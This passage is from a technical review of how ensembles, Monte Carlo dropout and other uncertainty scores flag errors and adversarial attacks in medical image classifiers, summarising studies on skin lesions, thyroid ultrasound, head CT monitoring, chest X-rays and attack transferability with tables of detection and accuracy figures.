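The difference *I* is the disagreement, which papers also call mutual information or epistemic uncertainty. It is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. The average member entropy is supposed to capture ambiguity in the scan itself, such as blur, that would remain however much data the developers collected, and disagreement to capture gaps in what the members learned, which more data could fill.

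Suppose that five members each give a probability that a lesion is malignant, and that the lesion is in fact malignant.

| Members' probabilities of malignancy | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.217 | 0.476 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

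In the middle row, the four confident members each have an entropy of 0.098 and the undecided one has 0.693, which gives the average of 0.217. A hospital might refer any case with an entropy above 0.30 or, under a different policy, any case with a disagreement above 0.10. It would refer the lesion that splits the members under either policy. When all five members are undecided, it would refer the lesion under the entropy policy but not under the disagreement policy, because five identical answers count as perfect agreement even when each is 50/50.

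When all five members give a cancer 0.02, neither policy refers it. The ensemble labels it benign with 98% confidence, which is a silent failure. A better formula wouldn't help, because a harmless mole can also get 0.02 from all five members, and any rule that uses only their outputs must treat the two alike.

### Which number to use

With two classes, the entropy of the mean contains no information beyond ordinary confidence. The larger probability determines the smaller, and entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises, so an entropy threshold of 0.30 is the same rule as a confidence threshold of about 0.91. In the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, softmax confidence and entropy have identical AURCs (the error rate averaged over referral thresholds) on skin lesions and lung nodules, both two-class tasks, and differ slightly on the tasks with more classes.

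Disagreement contains new information, but it isn't necessarily the better guide to errors. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks from different random starting points to classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. They chose disagreement as their main referral score, but the variance of the members' outputs and softmax confidence both ranked the errors better, on AURC and on the related measure that Traub and colleagues proposed.

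The undecided lesion in the table suggests why confidence might win, since disagreement misses such errors. The lesion doesn't explain the result for variance, which is also zero when all members give 0.50. One possible reason is that disagreement heavily weights differences close to 0 or 1. Two members at 0.01 and 0.15 have a disagreement of 0.039, while two at 0.40 and 0.60 have only 0.020, although the first pair clearly agrees on "benign" and the second pair is split on the label. Variance ranks the pairs in the opposite order, at 0.005 and 0.010.

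Sadib's group used both disagreement and the predicted probability of malignancy. Their system first sends images with high disagreement to a radiologist. For the rest, it suggests no biopsy if the probability is low and a biopsy if it is high, and it sends anything in between to the radiologist too. This last step would catch the undecided lesion. On 5,000 images, the system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules, or 0.4%. Those 14 are silent failures of the most dangerous kind. Keeping the number this low required a radiologist to read 31% of the images.

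### Comparing ensembles with one network's softmax score

An ensemble may have a low error count because it makes fewer errors, even if it is not good at recognising them. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) aimed to separate accuracy from the ability to detect errors. They tested nine confidence scores on six datasets: pneumonia on chest X-rays, tumours on breast ultrasound, diabetic retinopathy on photographs of the retina, and small images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The scores included plain softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs, and ensembles of three networks.

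When the researchers measured only how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, no score consistently beat plain softmax from a single network. The same was true for two other network architectures. The ensembles did diagnose more accurately. For example, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.2% on the kidney cells and from 90.2% to 92.1% on the abdominal organs.

This finding also affects how to read other papers, many of which report AURC. When a confidence score is useless for finding errors, AURC equals the error rate, as it did for Model A. An ensemble that errs on 8% of scans would therefore seem 20% better at selective prediction than a network that errs on 10%, even if neither model's confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, Bernhardt and colleagues avoided AURC and reported failure AUROC and the share of errors missed at a 20% false alarm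 rate.

They also trained every network with dropout, even those that didn't use it at diagnosis. Some earlier comparisons had set Monte Carlo dropout against a softmax score from a network trained without dropout, so a better result may have come from the training and not from the repeated runs.

Older medical studies reached mixed conclusions, as the review by Kurz's group shows. Filos and colleagues got the best results on diabetic retinopathy by combining dropout with an ensemble. Linmans and colleagues found that ensembles beat plain softmax on breast cancer in tissue slides, but Monte Carlo dropout didn't. These studies suggest that an ensemble may still help on a particular task, so the result from Bernhardt's group is best read as a failure to find a reliable advantage. The group's ensembles had only three members, which may have limited their performance.

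The scores had a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance, so referring the least confident cases would help. But on most datasets, the share of errors missed at a 20% false alarm rate was still very high.

### New hospitals and unfamiliar lesions

Bernhardt's group mostly tested networks on images like those in training. Bungert's group made the test images differ from the training images in ways a hospital would encounter. They kept all images from certain clinics or all lesions of certain types out of training, or added blur, noise and changes in brightness to the test images. Monte Carlo dropout, scored by its mean softmax confidence, was the best method overall. The AURCs, in percent, show how large its advantage was.

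| Task | Test images | Plain softmax | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | like the training images | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Chest X-rays | from an unfamiliar source | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| Lung nodules on CT | like the training images | 6.69 | 5.80 |
| Lung nodules on CT | of an unfamiliar appearance | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Cell microscopy | like the training images | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Cell microscopy | corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 |
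| Skin lesions | like the training images | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Skin lesions | of types absent from training | 49.3 | 49.3 |

Dropout changed these figures by one point at most. It had no measurable effect on the skin images, which suggests that switching units off hardly changed the order of the skin network's confidence scores. Unfamiliar lesion types, however, raised the figure for skin by almost 49 points. Averaged over all thresholds, about half of the answers the system delivered on those lesions were wrong.

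The averages also hide cases where a method worked well on one set of images and badly on another. On chest X-rays, dropout helped when the researchers brightened the images but hurt when they darkened them. Another method, by DeVries and Taylor, outperformed all others on skin images from one unfamiliar clinic but did poorly on images from a second. So a hospital can't assume a score that worked elsewhere will work on its own scanners.

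Some of the worst errors came from one of the held-back clinics, where many malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. They looked much like benign lesions, so the network placed them deep among the benign cases with high confidence. An ensemble made by retraining the same network from different starting points wouldn't obviously help, because every member would learn from the same misleading examples. Bungert's group didn't test whether separately trained networks would have caught more of these errors. Their benchmark covers neither deep ensembles nor test-time augmentation, and it has no score based on disagreement.

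In one such test, Sadib and colleagues applied their five-member thyroid ensemble, with all its thresholds fixed, to 614 ultrasound images from a different dataset. The diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, the expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the share of images that the system sent to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%. The safeguard worked in the sense that the ensemble withheld most of its answers when it became less accurate. But referring that many scans saves a radiologist very little work, and the poor calibration makes the remaining answers hard to trust.

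### DEGRE, a gate that learns when to refer

Developers can train a small network to decide which cases to refer, instead of choosing a formula and a threshold by hand. Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEGRE* for ensembles of three and five networks. They ran the ensemble on labelled scans that its members hadn't trained on and recorded whether each answer was right. A small "gating" network then learned to predict the errors from the ensemble's confidence and the disagreement among its members. Averaged over twelve sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images, AURC was 68.2% lower than for a standard ensemble that refers cases by confidence alone. The researchers also compared DEGRE with Monte Carlo dropout, two methods of recalibrating probabilities, and detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs.

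The abstract describes disagreement as the variance between members, but the equation in the paper defines it as the entropy of the mean prediction. By that definition, the gate receives the same inputs for the lesion that splits the members and the lesion on which all are undecided. In a two-class task, the entropy also adds no information beyond the confidence. If the gate rates lower confidence as riskier, it will rank the cases exactly as a confidence threshold does and have the same AURC. Any gain on such tasks must have another source, perhaps the unequal weights that DEGRE can give the members or a gate that rates some high-confidence scans as riskier than less confident ones. The paper's ablation tests, which remove or replace parts of the system, don't separate these explanations.

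Some of the gains also look smaller when counted in patients. On a set of head CTs, the AURC fell from 0.0334 for the standard five-member ensemble to 0.0089 for DEGRE. Every referral rate for that set is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the test set probably held 30 scans. In that case, the standard ensemble referred five scans and got two of the remaining 25 wrong, while DEGRE referred two and got two of the remaining 28 wrong, so both had the same number of silent failures.

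On a larger set of brain haemorrhage scans, the AURC fell by four-fifths, from 0.0221 to 0.0043. But at the thresholds the researchers chose, accuracy on the accepted scans was 95.4% with DEGRE and 94.8% without it, and DEGRE referred more scans (7.4% against 4.6%). When Hong and colleagues replaced the trained gate with a fixed rule for combining confidence and disagreement, AURC improved on the head CTs but got worse on a set of COVID-19 scans.

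Another weakness of a learned gate is that it can only learn from errors it has seen. An ensemble with 99% accuracy makes about ten errors per thousand scans, so a modest validation set contains few errors, all from the hospitals that supplied the data. Hong's group acknowledges that the gate depends on the quality of this set and that a shift in the data can harm its performance.

### Stanford's monitor for a sealed product

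All these scores require access to the model's probabilities, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic product may get only a yes or no. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University built a separate ensemble to monitor such a product. They trained five networks with different architectures on 18,370 public head CTs to detect bleeding in the skull. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the monitor reports how many of the five agree with the product.

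The researchers tried it on 2,919 scans with a commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the monitor failed to detect the product's error in only 4% of cases. That figure is the 138 missed errors as a share of all scans, but they make up 23% of the product's 592 errors. Most of the missed errors involved either very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled a bleed, so they are real examples of the lesion that every member scored at 0.02. The monitor also gave false reassurance in these cases, because full agreement is a signal for the radiologist to have more confidence in the product. Fang and colleagues regard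 this as a particular concern.

The counts imply that the product missed 532 bleeds and that all five networks agreed with it on 117 of them. Probably more than 117 of the missed bleeds would get no warning, because when the product finds no bleed, the recommended rule gives a low-confidence warning only if all five networks disagree with it. If one to four disagree, the radiologist is told to trust the product about as much as usual.

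Fang's group weighed the monitor's benefits against its false alarms at three levels of prevalence, assuming radiologists would correct every error it flagged. When the product reported a bleed and 5% of patients had one, accuracy rose by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of scans. The gain is large because the product's positive reports are unreliable when bleeds are rare. Judging from its error rates, fewer than half of those reports would be right at 5% prevalence. When the product reported no bleed, the monitor was clearly worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30%. At 5%, accuracy rose by 0.41% in relative terms, and the false alarm rate was 1.4%.

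These figures compare the product with and without a monitor. They don't show that five networks are better than another way of choosing scans for a second look, though many alternatives wouldn't work with a sealed product. Adding networks helped up to a point, and the team recommends four or five. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance varied by gender, age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly.

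### Rotating the X-ray

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for errors that come with high confidence. Their method resembles test-time augmentation, but it measures changes inside a network and not in the diagnosis. A network called RAD-DINO, which its developers trained on chest X-rays, converts an image *x* into a list of 768 numbers, *z*₀. The researchers rotate the image by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, convert each rotated copy *t* into its own list *z*ₜ, and add up the distances from the original:

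$$s(x) = \sum_{t} \lVert z_t - z_0 \rVert_2$$

They sorted about 43,000 test images into four groups by this score and measured how well three classifiers detected four conditions in each group. Recall, the share of sick patients whom the classifier identified, was lowest in the most rotation-sensitive group. For fluid around the lungs, the recall of the classifier built on RAD-DINO fell from 0.79 in the second most sensitive group to 0.61 in the most sensitive one, while its mean confidence rose from 0.82 to 0.91. A confidence threshold would therefore fail to flag many of the images on which the classifier was missing the most disease.

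That is a useful warning, but the high confidence came from healthy patients. Among patients with fluid around the lungs, mean confidence was about the same in the most and least sensitive groups (0.78 and 0.79). The most sensitive group was also 11 years younger on average than the least sensitive. The classifiers separated sick from healthy patients better in the most sensitive group than elsewhere, with a diagnostic AUROC of 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. They may have missed more disease in this group because the fixed cut-off of 0.5 was too high for these patients. If so, a lower cut-off could recover some of the missed cases without any referral.

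To test whether the drop in recall came from differences in how common each disease was, Shu and colleagues resampled the other groups to match. The gap remained, as would be expected, because recall counts only sick patients and doesn't depend on how many healthy ones there are. The researchers compared their score only with the classifiers' average confidence and reported neither a failure AUROC nor an AURC, so it is unclear whether referring the most rotation-sensitive quarter would catch more errors than referring the least confident quarter, or than an ensemble would.

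### Accidental errors and attacks

The errors in all of these studies were accidental, and such errors tend to occur on difficult scans, such as those with faint bleeding, where at least some ensemble members are likely to be uncertain. An attacker can start from an easy scan and choose the change that produces the wrong answer, so how well a score detects ordinary errors is a poor guide to how well it will detect attacks.

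An ensemble could do better or worse on attacked images than on ordinary errors, depending on how many members the attack fools. Suppose all five members score a clear melanoma at 0.98, and an attack lowers one member's score to 0.02 but leaves the others unchanged. The mean falls only to 0.79, so the label is still correct, and disagreement rises from zero to 0.42, more than enough for a referral. If the attack instead lowers all five scores to 0.02, disagreement stays at zero and the melanoma gets the same scores as a harmless mole.

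## Do ensembles and uncertainty scores catch attacks that were not aimed at them?

Every attack in this section assumes the simplest kind of attacker, who wants a wrong label and ignores any detector that might check the scan. These attacks should be the easiest to catch, so a detector that misses them is unlikely to stop an attacker who has prepared for it. Catching them doesn't show that a detector would also catch attacks designed to evade it.

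### Why the members might disagree

Most possible combinations of pixels look like static, and real scans occupy only a tiny part of the space of all images. Researchers call that part the image manifold. According to one hypothesis, an attack pushes a scan off the manifold, into a region where training never forced the members of an ensemble to agree. The members should then disagree more about the attacked scan than about an ordinary one, even if a clinician can't tell the two scans apart.

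Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which uncertainty scores should respond to this. Entropy and disagreement should both rise on inputs far from the training data. But entropy also rises for ordinary ambiguous images, so an entropy detector would flag a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 as an attack. Disagreement should stay low for such images, as it did for the lesion on which all five members were undecided.

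To check this, they blended pairs of digits in two ways. Overlaying the pixels produced a double exposure unlike any training image. The second method used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Blending the compressed versions gradually turned one digit into the other, and the images in between still looked like handwriting. Entropy was high in both cases wherever the class was unclear. Disagreement peaked for the overlaid digits and stayed roughly constant for the gradual change. Disagreement can therefore pick out unfamiliar images, though none of these blends was an attack.

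An attacker can also suppress the disagreement score without knowing that it exists, by pushing the ensemble's mean prediction far enough towards a wrong class. Once that class is well ahead, the entropy of the mean prediction falls. Disagreement equals this entropy minus the members' average entropy, which is never negative, so disagreement can't exceed the entropy of the mean prediction. In a two-class task, a mean confidence of 98% gives an entropy of 0.098. A hospital that refers scans with a disagreement above 0.10 would therefore never refer such a scan, whatever the individual members had answered.

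### Dropout on photographs of cats and dogs

Smith and Gal measured the net result on photographs of cats and dogs, using a standard network and 20 dropout runs per image. They made attacked images with the one-step attack, an iterative attack, and an iterative attack with momentum, which keeps some of the direction of its earlier steps. They then tested how well the scores separated these images from ordinary photographs, some of which contained random noise. The results below are for a budget of 5, presumably out of 255 brightness levels.

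| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Disagreement was the only useful score, and it was weak. Even against the iterative attack, it was higher for an ordinary photograph than for an attacked one in about 27% of pairs. Against one-step attacks that changed the label, it did no better than chance. Doubling the budget made little difference.

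For the two iterative attacks, the AUROCs for entropy are close to zero because the network was usually more confident about the attacked photographs than about the ordinary ones. A detector that flagged photographs with unusually high confidence would have had an AUROC of 0.93 against the iterative attack. Smith and Gal suspect that this dataset contains many ambiguous photographs. The rule would be fragile in a hospital because, where most ordinary images get high confidence, it would flag many of them.

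The paper concludes that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but on this task the iterative attack changed 90% of labels with dropout on and only 76% with it off. Dropout also lowered the network's accuracy on these photographs, which is unusual, so the comparison may not apply to other networks.

To see where dropout underestimates uncertainty, Smith and Gal returned to the handwritten digits and mapped how much the dropout runs disagreed across the autoencoder's compressed space. They found "holes" where the images were meaningless but the network was very confident. The network classified one of these shapes as a 2. They attribute the holes to the dropout runs all being variations on a single solution to the training task. Other solutions that fit the training data equally well might give different answers in the holes, but dropout doesn't sample them. Some of the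 holes disappeared when Smith and Gal combined several dropout networks trained from different starting points. This is a reason to expect separately trained networks to detect more attacks, but they didn't test whether the combination did.

Smith and Gal also explain why an early dropout detector, which an adaptive attack later defeated, worked reasonably well using the variance of the outputs instead of disagreement. Variance, summed over the classes, is the first term in a series that approximates disagreement. The approximation is worst for probabilities near 0 and 1, where disagreement gives differences more weight than variance does. Strong attacks push the probabilities toward these extremes.

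### Detection rates on Pap smears

An AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a hospital would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate. *DAPHne*, a 2026 workshop paper by Babuc, reports these detection rates for images of Pap smear cells and colon lesions. Babuc set each score's threshold to flag about 2% of untampered images. The last column shows attacks with no fixed budget, made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce plausible perturbations.

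| Attacks detected by | One-step, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 62.1% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 41.8% |
| Entropy | 65.7% | 72.3% | 74.8% | 48.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.4% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| DAPHne | 84.6% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 81.6% |

Monte Carlo dropout, the only ensemble-type score in the table, caught 7 to 8 percentage points more of the one-step and PGD attacks than plain confidence did, and 12 points more of the GAN attacks. It still missed more than a fifth of the attacks in every column. DAPHne, Babuc's detector, uses a single network and adds two warning signs, low confidence and a large gradient (high sensitivity to small pixel changes).

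For both PGD and dropout, the larger budget made detection slightly easier. At 8/255, dropout caught 78% of the attacks, and these ranked as more suspicious than about 98% of the untampered images. Its AUROC was 0.85, so the 22% it missed must have ranked above only about a third of the untampered images. The missed attacks therefore tended to look less suspicious than a typical untampered image, and lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms before it caught most of them.

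Even so, these detection rates are surprisingly high. The PGD attack by Finlayson's group raised mean confidence to 100%, so a detector that flags low confidence would miss almost all of those images. The networks and images differ, but the definition of an attack may matter too. Babuc's threat model includes attackers who only lower the model's confidence. If the test included images that kept the correct label with less confidence, flagging them would count as a success even though there was no wrong diagnosis to prevent. The colon dataset is also tiny, with 76 lesions, about 11 of them in the test portion.

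### Ensembles that keep the right answer

Some researchers have tried to build ensembles that still diagnose correctly under attack, which would make detection less important. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification with Latent-Guided Diffusion*, start by measuring how much an attack changes the internal representation of an image after each successive block of a vision transformer. The change grew with depth, so features from the early blocks should be safer to use.

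Their ensemble, LaDiNE, has five members that share these early blocks. The first member uses the output of block one, the second uses the output of block two, and so on. Each member passes its features through a small network to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a prediction. LaDiNE draws 20 predictions from each member and averages all 100.

SEViT, an earlier method by Almalik and colleagues, also compares classifiers on a transformer's intermediate layers but still relies on the transformer's final prediction. Shen's group tested both methods on 700 chest X-rays for tuberculosis and 1,960 skin images for melanoma, with an attack budget of 0.03, or nearly 8 of 255 brightness levels.

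| Accuracy under attack | Chest, one-step | Chest, PGD | Skin, one-step | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vision transformer | 15.4% | 0.1% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 34.7% | 0% | 20.7% | 0% |
| SEViT | 85.9% | 92.8% | 54.2% | 51.5% |
| LaDiNE | 94.9% | 96.1% | 60.2% | 61.6% |

LaDiNE did well on the chest X-rays, where its accuracy on untampered images was 99.9%. On the skin images, its accuracy fell from 94.2% to about 60% when they were tampered with. Half of the skin test images were malignant, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

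LaDiNE was slightly more accurate against PGD than against the one-step attack, although PGD is normally stronger. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the perturbations on a backbone network, such as the vision transformer, rather than on LaDiNE itself. PGD fits its perturbations closely to the network it attacks, so they may have less effect on a different one. These results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate LaDiNE would be against an attacker who uses its gradients.

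The zeros for the deep ensemble mean that it mislabeled every attacked scan. If its members disagreed on every one, a referral rule could still have sent them all to a clinician. If they agreed, every scan was a silent failure. Shen and colleagues don't report which happened, because they measured accuracy and calibration and set no referral threshold.

Their calibration results don't resolve this question either. LaDiNE had a lower expected calibration error than the deep ensemble under the one-step attack. But confidence in a two-class task is at least 50%, so the deep ensemble, with an accuracy of 20.7%, must have a calibration error of at least 0.29, no matter how well its confidence scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones. LaDiNE's better accuracy alone could explain much of the difference.

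Shen's group compared the spread of LaDiNE's predictions when it was right and when it was wrong, but only on X-rays with heavy random noise. For tuberculosis, the middle 95% of the predictions covered a range of 0.43 when LaDiNE was right and 0.86 when it was wrong, a useful difference. For healthy predictions, both ranges were almost exactly 1.00, so the spread could not have separated correct healthy predictions from missed tuberculosis cases.

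### Voting over altered copies

Test-time augmentation is a kind of ensemble that needs only one trained network, because the votes are that network's predictions on altered copies of the same image. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested this on DenseNet121, a network often used for chest X-rays. They trained it to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, then attacked 150 test images with the one-step method and a budget of 0.021. For the vote, they made five copies of each attacked image by flipping it or shifting it by up to five pixels.

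Accuracy was 89.3% on untampered images (134 correct), 61.3% under attack (92 correct), and 72.7% under attack with the vote (109 correct). A gain of 17 images is modest on such a small test. Gabriel and Yusuf call the recovery insufficient, which is fair, but they measured only how much accuracy the vote restored. They did not report how the five votes split or how many cases a referral rule would have flagged. A three-to-two vote for the wrong diagnosis counts as a failure in their table, though a hospital could have used the split as a reason to refer the patient.

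The attack was also weak. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the budget to 0.043, the undefended network's accuracy was 64.0%, slightly higher than the 62.0% they recorded at 0.021 in the same experiment. An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller change, so a well-chosen attack would never do worse. The single-step attack evidently did not make full use of the budget, and the vote might recover much less accuracy against an iterative attack.

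### Looking inside one network

The best detection results on medical images come from detectors that aren't ensembles of diagnostic networks. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used the same three tasks as Finlayson's group: diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They found that the networks were unusually easy to attack, but that the attacks were also unusually easy to detect.

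Each of three iterative attacks reduced accuracy below 0.5% on every task with a perturbation budget of 1/255, which is a very small change. Ma and colleagues say that attacks on everyday photographs, by contrast, often need more than 8/255. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the attacks on photographs had to produce one particular wrong class, while the medical attacks could produce any wrong class.

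They offer two explanations. The first is that medical images contain complex textures across large areas, which gives an attacker many sensitive pixels to alter. The second, which they consider more important, is that developers use networks designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday objects for much simpler medical tasks. This makes the loss rise very steeply around a medical image, so a slight change to the pixels can greatly change the output.

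The detectors used the network's internal features, the numbers that it calculates before the final label. One of them, kernel density, checks whether an image's features resemble those of training images with the same label. For an image *x* that the network assigns to class *k*, with features *z*(*x*), it averages the similarity to the training images *X*ₖ of that class:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

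Here σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If an attack makes the network label a benign mole malignant, but the image's features are far from those of the malignant moles in the training set, *K* is low and the detector can flag it.

The kernel density detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against all four attacks on all three tasks. A classifier trained directly on the features did almost as well. The abstract's claim of over 98% applies only to these two of the four detectors tested. A third detector, which estimates how many dimensions the nearby features occupy, had an AUROC of 0.65 for one-step attacks on skin images.

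Ma's group suggests that detection is easy because the attacks disturb areas well outside the lesion. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network shifted from the lesion to parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. The same steep response that makes an attack easy may also cause these large internal changes. This would explain how attacked scans can produce abnormal activity inside a network that classifies them with 100% confidence. An ensemble that compares only its members' final probabilities would not use this evidence.

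These detectors had advantages that a hospital's might lack. Ma's group trained them on labelled examples of attacked images, mostly from the same attack used to test them. The group also trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, and the AUROC was 1.00 every time. But that test used all the data for both training and testing, so the detector had already seen the same untampered images, and its perfect scores don't show that it would work on new patients. The paper gives no false alarm rates and doesn't restate the budget for the detection tests. The skin test set had only 107 images, too few to measure a false alarm rate of around 1% with any precision.

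### Adding noise to the scan

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* describes another detector that needs only one network. The detector adds random noise to the image eight times, takes the median change in the prediction, and treats a large change as a sign of attack. The researchers tested it with three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. With a standard noise level and an automatic threshold, it detected 94.8% of attacked images on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. The detection rate for individual combinations of attack, network and dataset ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%.

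The budget in the one-step and PGD tests was small, at most 0.01, and the attacks were even weaker than that suggests because the iterative ones stopped as soon as the label changed. As the mole example showed, an image just past the boundary between two classes can have confidence only slightly above 50%, so an ordinary confidence threshold might also catch it. The researchers compared their detector with one based on internal features but not with a confidence threshold.

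Noise is also more effective against an attack that stops early. Random noise barely moves the logit in the linear mole classifier, but a real network has curved boundaries, so noise could move an image back to the correct class if the attack had only just changed its label. An image far inside the wrong class might keep its label and show no large change.

The researchers also removed attacks that failed to change the label. When they included the failed attacks for one network on chest X-rays, the detection rate was 86.1%, with false alarms still at 3.0%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the detector is worse, because missing a failed attack doesn't harm the patient.

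They claim in their conclusion that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, though earlier they say more cautiously that evading it is as hard as creating an attack that resists noise. They don't report trying to do so. Han and colleagues had already come close with heart tracings (ECGs), since most of their altered ECGs kept the wrong label after noise was added. ECGs differ from X-rays, but the result makes it hard to accept that noise-resistant attacks are impossible.

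### Testing scans in batches

A hospital or insurer could also check a whole group of images for signs of attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set known to be untampered. It measures how the two groups differ in the spread of one network's internal features and in how those features vary when random noise is added to the images.

To decide whether the differences are large enough for an alarm, the test pools the images from the batch and the reference set, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and recalculates the differences each time. The alarm goes off if the batch and the reference set differ more than the two new groups do in 95% of the shuffles. This limits false alarms to about 5% of untampered batches, as long as ordinary incoming images resemble the reference set.

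With a budget of 4/255 on small everyday photographs, USAD detected practically every batch of ten images when PGD had altered all ten. Untampered images made the task much harder:

| Untampered share of a batch of 50 | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 4% |

A batch of ten attacked images triggered the alarm almost every time, but a batch of ten attacked and 40 untampered images (80% untampered) triggered it only about a third of the time. The measure of spread alone flagged 78% of these mixed batches, so combining it with the other measure reduced detection here.

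Batch testing might suit the insurer from the earlier fraud scenario if a clinic altered most of the photographs in its claims. It would be much less useful for detecting a single altered scan among a day's patients, and an alarm wouldn't identify which scan to check. A new scanner could also trigger an alarm, because the method tests for any difference from the reference images, not specifically for attacks.

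The false alarm rates of batch and single-scan detectors aren't directly comparable either. USAD's 5% limit applies to a whole batch. If a single-scan detector with a 3% false alarm rate checked 50 untampered scans, and its errors were independent, it would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm. However, it would flag a particular scan, while a clinician following up a USAD alarm might have to read all 50.

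## Why do the members of an ensemble fail together, and can they be made to differ?

An attack gets past an ensemble's referral rule if it fools all the members in the same way. How often that happens depends on how easily an attacker can fool each member and, even more, on whether one perturbation works on several of them.

Suppose an attacker alters 10,000 scans, and each of five members misreads an altered scan with probability 0.2. If the members err independently, all five misread the same scan with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or on about three scans. A majority would be wrong on about 580 scans, but on nearly all of these at least one member would still be right, so a disagreement score could be used to flag them for a clinician. Now suppose 90% of the perturbations that fool one member also fool the rest. All five then err together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or on 1,800 scans.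 Each member is as accurate as before, but the ensemble makes more than 500 times as many unanimous errors.

Real ensembles are usually closer to the 90% case because adversarial inputs transfer. *TRS* (2021) defines an input as transferring between two models if both label the original correctly and both mislabel a version that an attacker altered to fool one of them. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, both models must give that label.

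Transfer is common because members that learn from the same data pick up the same fragile patterns (the non-robust features described earlier). Starting each member from different random parameters doesn't change which patterns predict the labels. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary three-member ensembles that labelled 93.9% of small everyday photographs correctly. They used other, separately trained ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each photograph, with a budget of 0.03. Practically no photograph kept its correct label in all 30 versions.

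Disagreement between ensemble members can help detect ordinary errors, which tend to occur on difficult scans, but the members can still share a weakness that an attacker can exploit on an easy scan.

### What medical models have in common

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how transfer depends on the way developers build medical models. They made perturbations on one network and tested them on another, using photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and small images of lymph node tissue. The perturbations changed each pixel by less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. Some networks started from random parameters, and others from parameters already tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many developers of medical AI use the second method, called pretraining, because it often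 raises accuracy.

The table gives the diagnostic AUROC of the attacked network, averaged over two attacks and two architectures. Lower values mean more transfer.

| Networks | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
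| Different architecture, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, both random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On the retinal images, an attack made using one pretrained network almost completely reversed another's ranking, so that diseased eyes scored lower than healthy ones. As a control, the researchers shuffled the same perturbations to random positions in the image. For randomly initialized networks, the shuffled perturbations lowered the retinal AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.85, so the damage came from the perturbations' pattern rather than their size.

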